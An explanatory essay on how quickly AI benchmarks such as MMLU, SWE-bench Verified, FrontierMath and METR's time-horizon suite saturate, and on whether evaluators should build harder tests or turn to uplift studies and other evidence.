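# How fast AI benchmarks saturate, and what that means for choosing evaluation research

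## What benchmark saturation is and how quickly it happens

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions to answer, bugs to fix in a program, or a simulated company network to break into. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments use them to judge what a malicious user could do with it.

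A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the highest score it allows, so its scores no longer distinguish them. Many recent benchmarks have saturated within months or a couple of years. Some researchers respond by building harder and better-designed benchmarks. Others want to rely less on fixed tests and more on other evidence, such as experiments that measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. Anyone choosing an evaluation project has to decide between these approaches, and that decision depends on how fast benchmarks saturate and why.

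### Three jobs, and how a test stops doing them

The simplest use of a benchmark is to show which of two models is better at some kind of task. Because the tasks stay the same, people can also use it to track progress by comparing scores from different years. The use that matters most for safety is to provide evidence that models' abilities don't exceed a stated level, which a benchmark does when the best models fail at tasks easier than those serious misuse would require. Evaluators call such evidence an upper bound, and AI companies have relied on upper bounds when arguing that a model is safe to release.

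A hypothetical test has 100 arithmetic problems, and its answer key is wrong for five of them. A model that solves every problem correctly scores 95, so that is the ceiling, the highest score the test allows in practice. Three models score 93, 94 and 95. With 100 questions, chance alone can put six or seven points between two equally good models at this level, so these scores don't show which model is best. A better model next year could not score above 95, so the test can no longer be used to measure progress. It also puts no upper bound on the models' ability, since nobody has found a problem too hard for them. It does still show that all three can solve nearly any problem of this kind, unlike an older model that scored 60.

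Suppose instead that the three models had scored 41, 42 and 43. The test still could not rank them, but it would give an upper bound on their ability, because every model fails more than half the problems. This is stagnation, where the best models are indistinguishable but score far below the maximum.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the ceiling, and stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but not approaching the ceiling. Stagnation may come from a limit of current models, noise in the scoring or a defect in the test, and a new kind of model can end it. They acknowledge that the two states are often hard to tell apart because few benchmarks have a reliable estimate of their ceiling.

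Flat scores are weak evidence that progress on a benchmark has ended, because scores sometimes jump after a long plateau. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in image and language processing and found that a large fraction moved quickly towards saturation. They then grouped 1,079 of the longer score histories by shape. In 378 of them, scores came close to their highest value early and barely moved afterwards. Another 241 looked more like a long plateau followed by a jump.

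Reaching human level is different from saturation, since models can pass the human score and still differ from one another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, wrote a set of open-ended biology questions on which human experts scored 38%. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, the best models beat the experts by about 60% in relative terms. That is a score of roughly 61%, which still leaves much room for improvement.

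### MMLU, GPQA and SWE-bench

Scores can flatten near the top because models have mastered the task or because faulty items limit the highest possible score. Scores can also overstate models' ability, usually because of contamination, which means that a benchmark's items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The histories of three well-known benchmarks show different mixtures of these causes.

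MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released in 2020, is a multiple-choice exam in subjects ranging from genetics to international law. Random guessing earns 25%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces models' scores on it. The best model at publication, OpenAI's GPT-3, scored 43.9%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, a gain of more than 42 points in about three years. Scores rose by less than four points over the next two years, to 88.7% with GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% with GPT-4.1 in 2025. The leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, close enough for the differences to be noise, and developers have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

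Lee points out that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, which puts the ceiling near 93%. GPT-4.1 therefore had about three points left to gain, rather than the almost ten that a ceiling of 100% would suggest. Scores rose mostly because models mastered the material, and they levelled off where they did because of the faulty questions. Contamination may also have raised scores, since the questions have been public for years, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell by how much.

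GPQA, a set of science questions often described as PhD-level, was released at the end of 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, describes it as an expensive, high-effort test. Several experts reviewed each question. They also tried questions from one another's fields, which confirmed that the chemistry questions were very hard for physicists. Scores rose sharply in December 2024 with the release of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning model" (a model that works through a problem at length before answering). Some mathematics benchmarks saturated completely at that point, but GPQA did not. Burnham argues that it was only really saturated in the winter of 2025, two years after its release. He considers this a success because the test lasted through the change from one kind of model to the next.

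How long GPQA lasted depends on what it was used for. It lasted about two years if we count until the best models clustered near the maximum score, but only about one if we count the time when a low score was good evidence of what models couldn't do. Its questions were extremely hard for AI in early 2024, and scarcely a year later it was already on its way to saturation. A test stops providing that evidence while scores are rising steeply, when it may still be very good at ranking models. An estimate of how long benchmarks last is therefore hard to use without knowing which use its author had in mind, and people building a test to support safety decisions should probably plan for the shorter lifespan.

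SWE-bench, the third case, is the messiest. It came out in 2023 and measures whether a model can fix real software. Each item is based on an issue (a bug report or change request) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix. The benchmark grades it with tests that the model never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

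Many of the original SWE-bench items were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected good solutions. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 items, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Its scores became standard in announcements of new models. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

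OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the stagnation, with a fifth of the items still unsolved, to faults in the benchmark rather than the difficulty of the problems. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation detail. For example, one item fails any solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One of these items was based on a fix for three separate issues, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

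By these figures, about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass any of them and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems on which a strong model had struggled.

OpenAI first noticed contamination when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter that the problem statement does not ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement,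 and Gemini could do so given only a task's identification number.

This is good evidence that the items were in the training data of three competing companies, but weaker evidence of how much that raised their models' scores. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to coax them out of a model, which is very different from an ordinary run of the benchmark, and OpenAI does not estimate how much exposure raised scores. It does report that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, and for that reason it stopped publishing results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

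A score of about 80% on SWE-bench Verified reflects real skill, but also unfair marking, which lowers the score, and memorized answers, which raise it. These call for different remedies. Harder tasks help when models have mastered the existing ones, but they don't fix a faulty answer key, and correcting the key doesn't help if a model has already seen the answers.

### What evaluators have seen in their own tests

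People who build and run benchmarks say that they now saturate quickly. The host of an Epoch AI podcast said most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two, though Burnham, a guest, thought the pessimism was overdone. METR, a non-profit that measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish, ran into the problem in early 2026. Lee reports that after the newest model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, METR's staff called their estimate for that model "extremely noisy".

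AISI has recorded the process in detail in its tests of hacking ability. Those tests were still far from saturated at the end of 2025. The best models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from under 9% in late 2023, and had only just begun to complete tasks that require ten years' experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* raises saturation as one possible reason why two trend lines on a different benchmark, SWE-bench, were converging.

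By about May 2026, models could solve even the longest problems in the institute's own suite of self-contained hacking problems. Only six of these would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens on how much text the model could process (a token is a word or a piece of one). That limit is low for such models. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate the length of task at which the models start to fail.

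AISI therefore keeps the limit and accepts that its results understate what the models can do. This is a reasonable way to keep a benchmark partly useful, because scores under a fixed limit can still rank models and show a trend, at least until models reach the top score under that limit too. The scores cannot serve as an upper bound on what models can do, because an attacker would not be bound by the limit.

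AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack end to end. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both existing ranges, the first in six of ten attempts and the second in three. AISI then built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and, unlike an earlier range, no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

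Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and that no security team was watching the network. The developer's safeguards against hacking were also off. Without the error, Zero Energy might have taken longer to saturate, but all 23 completed runs succeeded, which does not suggest that the models barely passed.

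The range is saturated by success rate for these two models, and AISI describes the result as a lower bound on their abilities. The models still differ in time and cost. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

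## The case for building harder benchmarks

The most direct response to a saturated benchmark is to build a harder one. Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, defended this approach on the Epoch AI podcast in May 2026. Adamczewski accepted that benchmarks may now cover a smaller share of what people want to know about AI, and both agreed that good ones cost more to build than they used to. They still think new benchmarks are worth the money, including some that saturate quickly.

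### Why pay for a test that may not last?

Harder tasks take more expert time to write and more computing power to run. Adamczewski replies that the results also become more valuable, because it matters more to know what a powerful system can do than what a weak one can. He argues that if every existing benchmark were saturated, being the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would be hugely valuable. Burnham suggests measuring benchmark budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue, and by that standard a few million dollars is very little. This is a good reason for someone to pay for benchmarks, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will, since the builder bears the cost and everyone can read the results.

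Burnham also thinks there are plenty of tasks left to build benchmarks from. If people want AI to do a task and still can't get it to work after half a day of trying, that task can go into a benchmark. This is hard to dispute, but a task that AI fails today may be easy by the time the benchmark is ready. The podcast's host pressed them on the lead time between starting to build a benchmark and having usable results. A team could spend six months on a test and find it saturated on release.

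Burnham answers that even this result would be useful, because people often have only a vague sense that models have improved at some kind of work, and a score of 100% would measure that improvement. I agree if the question is whether models can do the work, but the result is much less useful to a team that needed to rank the best models or find an upper bound.

Much of their practical advice is about discovering such a failure early. Before building anything, a team can give a sample task to a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code and see how far it gets. The team can then publish a few items from the hard end of the planned range while it writes the rest. If a model solves them, the team can drop the project before spending most of the money. Adamczewski would like builders to work in small public steps, as open-source programmers do, instead of spending months on a polished paper.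 More staff can share much of the work, and AI tools speed up some of the rest. He guesses that the tools double his own speed, though he adds that people estimate this badly. AI helps less with ideas. Burnham has not been impressed by the unsolved mathematics problems it proposes for benchmarks.

They also recommend choosing tasks that matter in themselves. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer half of GPQA to affect the economy far more than such models did. Burnham thinks a high score shows only that a model can do tasks like those in the test. If someone wants those tasks done anyway, the score is informative even if it predicts nothing else.

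A few days after the podcast, Burnham went further in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). He writes that the older reasoning tests shared four features: they used only text, the answers were easy to grade, experts could do each task within hours, and experts were better at it than AI. He considers that combination obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of the four. In one test that wasn't limited to text, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The top models scored around 40%. Burnham thinks one person can still make an interesting benchmark of this kind in a week.

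### Exam questions that models had already failed

Humanity's Last Exam mostly keeps the old combination and makes the questions as hard as possible. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions cover topics as varied as Biblical Hebrew syllables and hummingbird tendons, and each has one definite answer. The preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes it as designed to be the final benchmark of its kind.

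*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version in *Nature*, describes how the organizers offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions and used AI models as the first filter. Contributors tested each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed it. For multiple choice, that meant doing worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve these and narrowed them to 6,000. Organizers and experts then approved the final set from those 6,000. The organizers kept some questions private to detect models that had merely learned the public ones.

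The best model in the launch results, DeepSeek R1, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, and GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the whole set. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that these low scores are partly a product of the filter. Today's models will score near zero on any set of questions they have just failed, whether the questions are far beyond them or only slightly. A low launch score is therefore weak evidence that a test built this way will last.

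The scores rose quickly. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record in February 2026 with 48.4%. The test's creators had written at launch that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 74.2% for that model, but the model was allowed to use tools, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with those from the launch.

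Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, so leading models still have some room to improve. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, so the exam still separates leading models almost two years after its release. But it was useful as evidence of what AI could not do for only about a year at most, and the *Nature* version no longer calls it the final benchmark of its kind.

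### Research-level problems with checkable answers

Epoch AI moved closer to real research with FrontierMath. When the benchmark launched in November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) described hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Epoch keeps nearly all of them private to prevent contamination. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and a computer checks it, so nobody has to read a proof.

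The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reports that leading models scored under 2% on FrontierMath at launch. The benchmark had three tiers of difficulty, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest problems might resist AI for several years. Reasoning models made progress sooner than that, and in July 2025 Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 problems. Most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a piece of research and condensed it into one question. The best score on Tier 4 at its release was about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its sample problems page that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

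Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% that autumn, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI then found more errors in the problems than expected. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults, and mathematicians reviewed what the models flagged. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch repaired 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, including 43 in Tier 4.

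In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems needed repair or removal, so a model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would have scored only 62%. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83.0% on the corrected version and Claude Fable 5 90.2%. Some of that rise presumably came from more accurate marking rather than from improvement in the models' mathematics.

The errors may also have misled Epoch about models' limits. In October 2025, Burnham estimated in Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that repeated attempts would not get the models of the time much further. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 had solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Faulty problems probably caused part of that apparent limit, as with SWE-bench Verified. Such errors are hard to find because few people can solve the problems and check the official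 answers.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位. Astra itself scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. The benchmark's design is vulnerable to shortcuts because a model can find the right number without being able to prove that it is right.

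Another complication is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of its problems and solutions. On Tier 4, Epoch found that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on those it could not. This is some evidence that OpenAI's access did not inflate that model's score, though the numbers of problems were small.

Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, was saturated 14 months after release, even though specialists spent weeks on each problem. Earlier in 2026, the FrontierMath team expected the benchmark to last another year or two, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, but Tier 4 was saturated within months.

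### Unsolved problems and fresh ones

Epoch had already released a pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026, made up of problems that no mathematician has solved. Using such problems means giving up the requirement that human experts beat AI. The solution to each problem is a concrete object, such as a polynomial or an algorithm, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. A solution would interest mathematicians regardless of what it showed about AI, which is what Burnham means by a task that matters in itself.

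The drawback is that the object a problem asks for may not exist. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites Epoch's estimate that 10–40% of the 50 problems are unsolvable, so nobody knows the highest achievable score. Epoch also removed two problems in July because its programs could not reliably recognize a correct solution. Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof, so they don't fit this format.

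FrontierMath Erdős tests whether models can prove or disprove 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them in August 2026 from the 652 that were still open, based on their interest and difficulty. Models must write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Because a disproof counts, a false conjecture is still a fair task. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access.

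Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch also gave Astra extra attempts with larger budgets, and across all attempts it solved five problems, at a cost of more than $220,000. These scores probably understate mathematical ability, since a model must also translate its argument into Lean. For one earlier Erdős problem, OpenAI's model produced an 18-page proof, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

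Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. Most of the work took place outside the benchmark's fixed budget and rules, so the 17 are not a benchmark score. Still, the supply of unsolved problems can shrink quickly, since a quarter of a list that Bloom had picked for its difficulty was solved in about two months.

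A solved problem is no longer a fair test for later models, because they may have learned the published proof in training. Epoch's remedy is to drop every problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. If a future model's data ran to November 2026, this rule would remove all 17 solved problems and leave 51. Astra's score would fall from 3% to zero, because the two problems it solved in September would be removed. The comparison would be fair, but it would exclude Astra's successes and cover only the problems that had gone unsolved longest. Failures on solved problems are still informative, because a new model that cannot solve a problem with a published proof is probably weaker than the model that first solved it.

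First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids this by using new problems for every round. Contributors draw the problems from their own research and have solved them but not published the solutions. This guarantees that each problem has an answer and that no model has seen it. Grading is harder, though, because the proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose and experts have to read them.

For the third batch, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours each on ten problems, and thirty experts met for two days in October to mark the anonymized solutions. GPT-6 Astra, working by itself, solved seven. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved none. In the previous batch, Astra solved five and ProofCouncil solved seven, though ProofCouncil was then using Astra's predecessor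 or an earlier setup.

New problems prevent contamination but not saturation. At least one system solved each of the ten problems, and the best system can gain only one more point at this level of difficulty. Replacing the problems also makes progress harder to track, because a gain of two problems out of ten could mean that the models improved or that the new set was easier. Expert reviewers do catch weaknesses that a right-or-wrong score would miss. For example, they found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions. The organizers will have to recruit reviewers again for the next batch, which is due in January 2027.

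### Tasks that can grow with the models

MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, is an attempt to avoid starting over each time a benchmark saturates. Adamczewski wanted a type of task he could make harder almost without limit while keeping the same setup, so he chose to have models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. The program can be a ten-line utility or, in principle, something like the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

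The model receives the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It tries out inputs, observes the outputs and writes its own version. The task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so a model can't pass by storing a table of known inputs and outputs.

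Adamczewski had expected the project's tasks to be very hard for AI. By the time of the podcast, before the full release, models had saturated many of the tasks he wrote early on. They could fairly reliably rebuild all but the largest programs, of around 100,000 lines, and his best guess was that a bigger budget would let them rebuild those too. He concluded that builders can make benchmarks too easy even when they try to allow for progress. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) already presented the project as evidence that AI could do some coding tasks that take weeks.

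The full benchmark of 25 programs followed in June. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. MirrorCode was far from saturated at release, but it left much less room for improvement than its builder had planned.

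The best-known result involves gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. That estimate is a guess, because nobody has paid engineers to do the work. The task is also technically unsolved, since the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. Contamination is possible because the original programs are open-source and models have probably seen their code. But memorization is unlikely to explain most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some that they had.

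Epoch has since adjusted the benchmark's difficulty. Its current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, up from 1 billion for most tasks. This keeps the benchmark useful for strong models, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. Testing models on larger programs also costs more. One attempt at one of the largest took 19 days and cost $2,600.

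Size is the only kind of difficulty that grows this way. Every MirrorCode task comes with an exact specification, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well a model handles software work with a vague goal. Adamczewski makes no firm prediction about when models will saturate the benchmark. He says he cares less about the date than about how large a program AI can build from an exact specification.

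## The case that fixed benchmarks can no longer show what AI cannot do

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, agrees that people can keep building harder benchmarks. But in an early 2026 post giving his own view rather than METR's, he argues that harder benchmarks won't help for much longer with their most important safety use, showing that a model can't do something dangerous.

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind depend on upper bounds on what a model can do, and a test that the model passes can't supply one. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its tests had shown that earlier models couldn't replace its junior researchers, but Opus 4.6 saturated them.

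Chan expects replacement tests to cost more and more. GPQA cost around $100,000 to make, which shocked many academics in 2024. He imagines adding 50 tasks to METR's test that would each take a skilled person 32 hours. To get human baselines, METR would need to have people do the tasks and measure how long they take. Two people per task would mean 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist work. Chan thinks this could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

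Burnham's comparison with revenue suggests that a million dollars is not much for an AI company, so time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Twenty specialists could work through 3,200 hours in a month, but first someone has to design the tasks, check them and find people able to do them, and much of this has to happen in sequence. Chan warns that models may saturate a benchmark before its builders finish it, as partly happened with MirrorCode.

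Chan predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. This could be true even if models still fail some of those benchmarks. They now fail at most of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, and may still be failing in mid-2027. But breaking into a company's network doesn't require settling an open conjecture, so failing at these problems is no evidence that a model can't break into a network. Chan is in effect predicting that evaluators will run out of tasks that are easier than the dangerous work but that models still fail.

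### Measuring difficulty in working hours

METR's time horizon is a good test of this argument because its scale has no maximum. METR introduced it in a March 2025 paper, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If METR has no reliable times, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate. The model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

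Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The formula that METR (2026) gives in a note on its statistical methods can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1. The curve then gives it a 20% chance on an eight-hour task, since 1/(1 + 4) is 0.2, and an 80% chance on a half-hour task. For each model, METR looks for the values of h and β that best fit the results.

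A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

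A percentage score can't go above 100, and 60% on one test is hard to compare with 60% on another. METR measures in hours, so it can add longer tasks as models improve and report the new results in the same unit. This lets it put GPT-2 and the models of 2025 on one chart, which shows the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

But the scale is reliable only over the range of task lengths tested. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. If the model solves nearly everything, that length falls among the few longest tasks or beyond them, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Short tasks don't help much. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of under four minutes, so those tasks provide almost no information about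 where it starts to struggle.

### How METR ran out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The change made METR's estimates of model ability more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The change also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which METR attributes to the new tasks having a slightly different spread of difficulty.

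Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the new set as "nearly saturated". The main reason was Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR put at 11 hours 59 minutes after correcting a statistical mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. A safety team that wanted an upper bound would have had to use 66 hours, more than twice the length of METR's longest task.

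The 12-hour estimate was fragile too. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks. METR also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, which improved the model's record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length. Most of the other reasonable methods METR tried also gave lower figures, but the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of method.

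On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. By then the benchmark could no longer provide an upper bound for the strongest models. Chan had already said the same about Opus 4.6 when *You're gonna need a bigger boat* asked why METR, which had the money, didn't add more long tasks. He replied that METR was working on it, but that long tasks are hard to make and money isn't the only obstacle.

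Cotra's forecasts show how hard it was to plan for this. On 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

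Cotra also doubts that the scale makes sense at that length. People can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but they can split a project that takes months, so a very long task may be a bundle of shorter ones. In the extreme case, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. She thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, because someone still has to understand how the pieces fit together. If it works even partly, we will learn less and less from adding longer tasks.

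In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research.

If the best model had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and horizons kept doubling every 131 days, the rate METR measured in January, the leading models would pass 100 hours in about March 2027. Starting from the lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes would delay this by about three months. Either way, METR would need tasks that take a person several working weeks by mid-2027, the date in Chan's forecast.

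The time horizon still tracks progress well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even the trend needs careful reading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

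The horizon may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, models have limits that the benchmark doesn't detect, and evaluators would have to look for them another way.

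### Experiments, surveys and inside access

One option Chan considers is the uplift study, which measures how much faster or better people work with AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers and found that AI slowed them down, which benchmark scores alone would not have predicted. When METR repeated the experiment with newer models, the developers seemed to work faster with AI, but in February 2026 it decided that the method had become unreliable. Some developers had declined to take part or had withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many were also running AI agents on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on each task a weaker measure of their speed.

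METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than its data showed. Such an underestimate is a serious weakness if the aim is an upper bound, because it makes a model look safer than it is.

In a newer study design, nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which gives an AI model further training. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because this design compares two models with each other and not with unaided work, it can't show how much either one helps in total. The pilot also used only one task, which will be saturated too if a later model makes the script about as fast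 as it can be.

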